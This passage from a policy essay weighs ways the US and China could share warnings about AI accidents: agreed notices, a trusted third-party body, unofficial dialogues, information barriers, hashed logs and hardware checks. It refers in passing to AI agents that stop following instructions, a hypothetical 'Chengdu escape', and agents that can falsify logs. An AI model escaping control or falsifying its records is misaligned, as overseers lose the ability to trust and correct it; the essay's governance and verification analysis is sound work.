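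Public documents show what each side is willing to say openly, which may differ from what it would share in a meeting, but they still help in choosing a first topic. Both countries worry about unreliable systems, and written procedures carry the least risk, so a shared procedure for reporting AI agents that stop following instructions looks like a sensible start.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes somewhat further than earlier work, including some risk evaluations among the areas where rivals have little to lose by cooperating. Chinese and American testers might also find it easier to compare results now. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory used some of the same methods as American and British evaluators, although Chinese laboratories had not yet systematically adopted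 tests for dangerous capabilities.

*The Closing Window* (2026) goes much further and suggests that the two countries tell each other where their main AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. This would help each government judge whether its rival was close to something catastrophic. But it would also show who was ahead, and in the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this knowledge can make both sides less careful. Washington treats even its threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities as secret, so it is unlikely to agree soon.

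An exchange on written procedures would need little more than approval from the officials in charge if it covered only published material. To share unpublished methods, the companies would have to consent, and their lawyers would have to check whether they needed an export licence.

### A third party that can keep a secret

A government that can't show its evidence to a rival could show it to a third party both sides trust. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson studied this arrangement in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). A government often knows from its spies that another country is breaking the rules, but says nothing for fear of exposing the spies. An international body can help if it can receive the intelligence, act on it and keep it secret.

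Carnegie and Carson's main case is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not secretly making nuclear weapons. After its inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War, the agency began to use more intelligence from its members. In February 1993, American officials showed its board satellite photographs of what looked like hidden nuclear waste sites in North Korea. Carnegie and Carson found that governments shared more intelligence after the agency improved its protection of secrets, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. They also warned that the governments with the most intelligence gain quiet influence over the body that receives it.

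The accused country may also never see the evidence. In 2008 the International Atomic Energy Agency questioned Iran about documents that appeared to describe work on a warhead. The agency had received many of them only in electronic form and was not allowed to give Iran copies. Iran called them forgeries. Chinese officials might react similarly if a third party assured them that secret American evidence showed the Chengdu escape was an accident.

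An AI version of the agency could compare an NSA intercept with the company's logs and tell Beijing only whether they matched. The NSA would still have to approve sharing the intercept with the agency, because American rules treat giving secrets to an international body as foreign disclosure. The agency would also be an obvious target for spies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led alliance to develop frontier AI and suggests that it could share information with adversaries and host inspections, but only with very high information security. Beijing is very unlikely to regard such an alliance as neutral.

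No existing body fits the role well. Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise, and Lee and Hedlin put its budget at almost $90 million, six times CAISI's. But Britain is one of Washington's closest intelligence partners. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the international network of AI safety institutes excluded China when it started. China has launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, but some in Washington regard it as a competitor, according to Xiao.

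Singapore has hosted scientists from many countries to discuss AI safety and might be acceptable to both sides, but hosting a conference is very different from running an agency that guards secrets. Smaller countries also have little practice in receiving reports of AI accidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that rules were most often missing for serious incident reporting.

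### Unofficial dialogues

Academics and former officials from the two countries also meet in "Track II" dialogues, which need no government agreement. The consultancy Concordia AI counts 12 such dialogues between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk. "Track 1.5" meetings mix officials with private participants. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), Chinese government agencies and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, at one such meeting in Beijing in August 2026. AI was one of several subjects discussed.

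People at these meetings can explain how their governments think and try out ideas that officials can't yet put forward. Brookings (2026) says its dialogue with Tsinghua University explored new issues before the governments had settled their positions, and that the dialogue survived more because of mutual interest than trust. Brookings explained in 2024 that the participants also worked discreetly, partly to help the governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly.

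Other dialogues publish what they agree on. In 2023, one called for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). Such statements don't reveal secrets, but companies are not required to follow them.

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warn that participants in such conversations may spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems or accidentally reveal what their country's systems can do. Lessons from regulating AI at home are a safer subject.

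An unofficial group could rehearse an urgent alert but couldn't send one, because its members don't have the company's logs and can't give orders to a hospital. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes how Israeli and Jordanian emergency workers practised responding to a simulated earthquake and developed a joint procedure for it. American and Chinese specialists could practise filling in the sample notice for an invented accident and see which questions the other side couldn't answer. They could then pass a better form to their governments. The duty officers most need the practice, but getting them to attend might be the hardest part.

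### Proof without disclosure

In the 1990s, nuclear scientists developed a way to answer a question about a secret object without revealing it. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency wanted inspectors to confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from weapons, but an ordinary radiation measurement could have revealed details of the warhead design. The scientists therefore put the detector and its computer behind an "information barrier", which showed inspectors only a green light for yes or a red light for no.

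The computer could check, for example, that the container held more than an agreed mass of plutonium and that the plutonium was weapons-grade. In August 2000, American scientists showed a Russian delegation a system at Los Alamos that checked six such properties on a real weapon component. The joint project with the International Atomic Energy Agency ended in 2002, and inspectors never used the system routinely.

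Repeated yes-or-no answers can still leak a secret. Suppose an inspector knows that the mass is between 0 and 8 kilograms and can choose a new limit each time. Asking whether it is above 4, and then above 2 or 6 depending on the answer, halves the range with each question, so five questions narrow it to 250 grams. The two sides therefore have to fix the limits in advance. The same would apply to a machine that reported only whether an AI model had passed a secret test.

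It is harder for both sides to trust the machine itself. The owner worries that it will leak the measurement, and the inspector worries that someone has rigged the lights. They can build several identical copies and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. The owner is unlikely to let the inspector take away the copy that measured the warhead, because it might still contain some of the measurement.

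AI companies could use a simpler method for their logs right away. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file into a short string of characters. Changing even a comma in the file changes the string, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the string. An American company could add random characters to each page of its logs, so that nobody could work out a short page by testing guesses, and then send Beijing the string for each page. If the company released a page weeks later, Chinese technicians could confirm that it hadn't altered the page since sending the string. They couldn't tell whether the page was accurate when the company sent the string, since agents can falsify logs.

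Checks on the computers themselves are less mature. Some AI chips have a sealed section that can run a program and sign a statement about it without revealing the program's data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) explains how a developer could use this section to prove facts about its work without showing the model's weights or design. But it describes the method as suitable only for tasks on a single chip, while companies train frontier models on hundreds or thousands of chips.

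*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) looks instead at the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that the two sides don't have to agree on a processor they both trust. Technicians at the hospital in Chengdu might compare the messages they received with a tamper-proof record of that traffic to learn whether the messages came from the American data centre, without seeing anything else the company had sent. But this is still research, and someone would have to install the equipment before the accident.

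*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys the technical feasibility of such hardware checks but does not cover legal, commercial or sovereignty concerns. Those concerns would probably determine whether the checks are used, since neither government is likely to let its rival's engineers attach a device to its most important data centres.

### Which questions the proposals help with

The proposals are at very different stages, and each helps with only some of the five questions.

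| Proposal | Questions it helps with | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed notice | Sent in time, believed when the recipient can check it | Easy to draft, but the two governments have published no form |
| Advance clearance and sanitised versions | Lawful, sent in time, answered | Familiar to American agencies, untried with China on AI |
| Exchange between technical bodies | Believed, because each side learns how the other tests | Promised, but neither government has announced a session |
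| Third party | Lawful, believed | Established for nuclear inspections, no suitable body for AI |
| Unofficial dialogues | Outlasts a political break | Already running |
| Proof without disclosure | Lawful, believed | Hashes in everyday use, hardware checks still in research |

Advance clearance may make a duty officer more willing to act, but none of these proposals will get a reply if Beijing's leaders have decided to stay silent, as they apparently did after the balloon incident.
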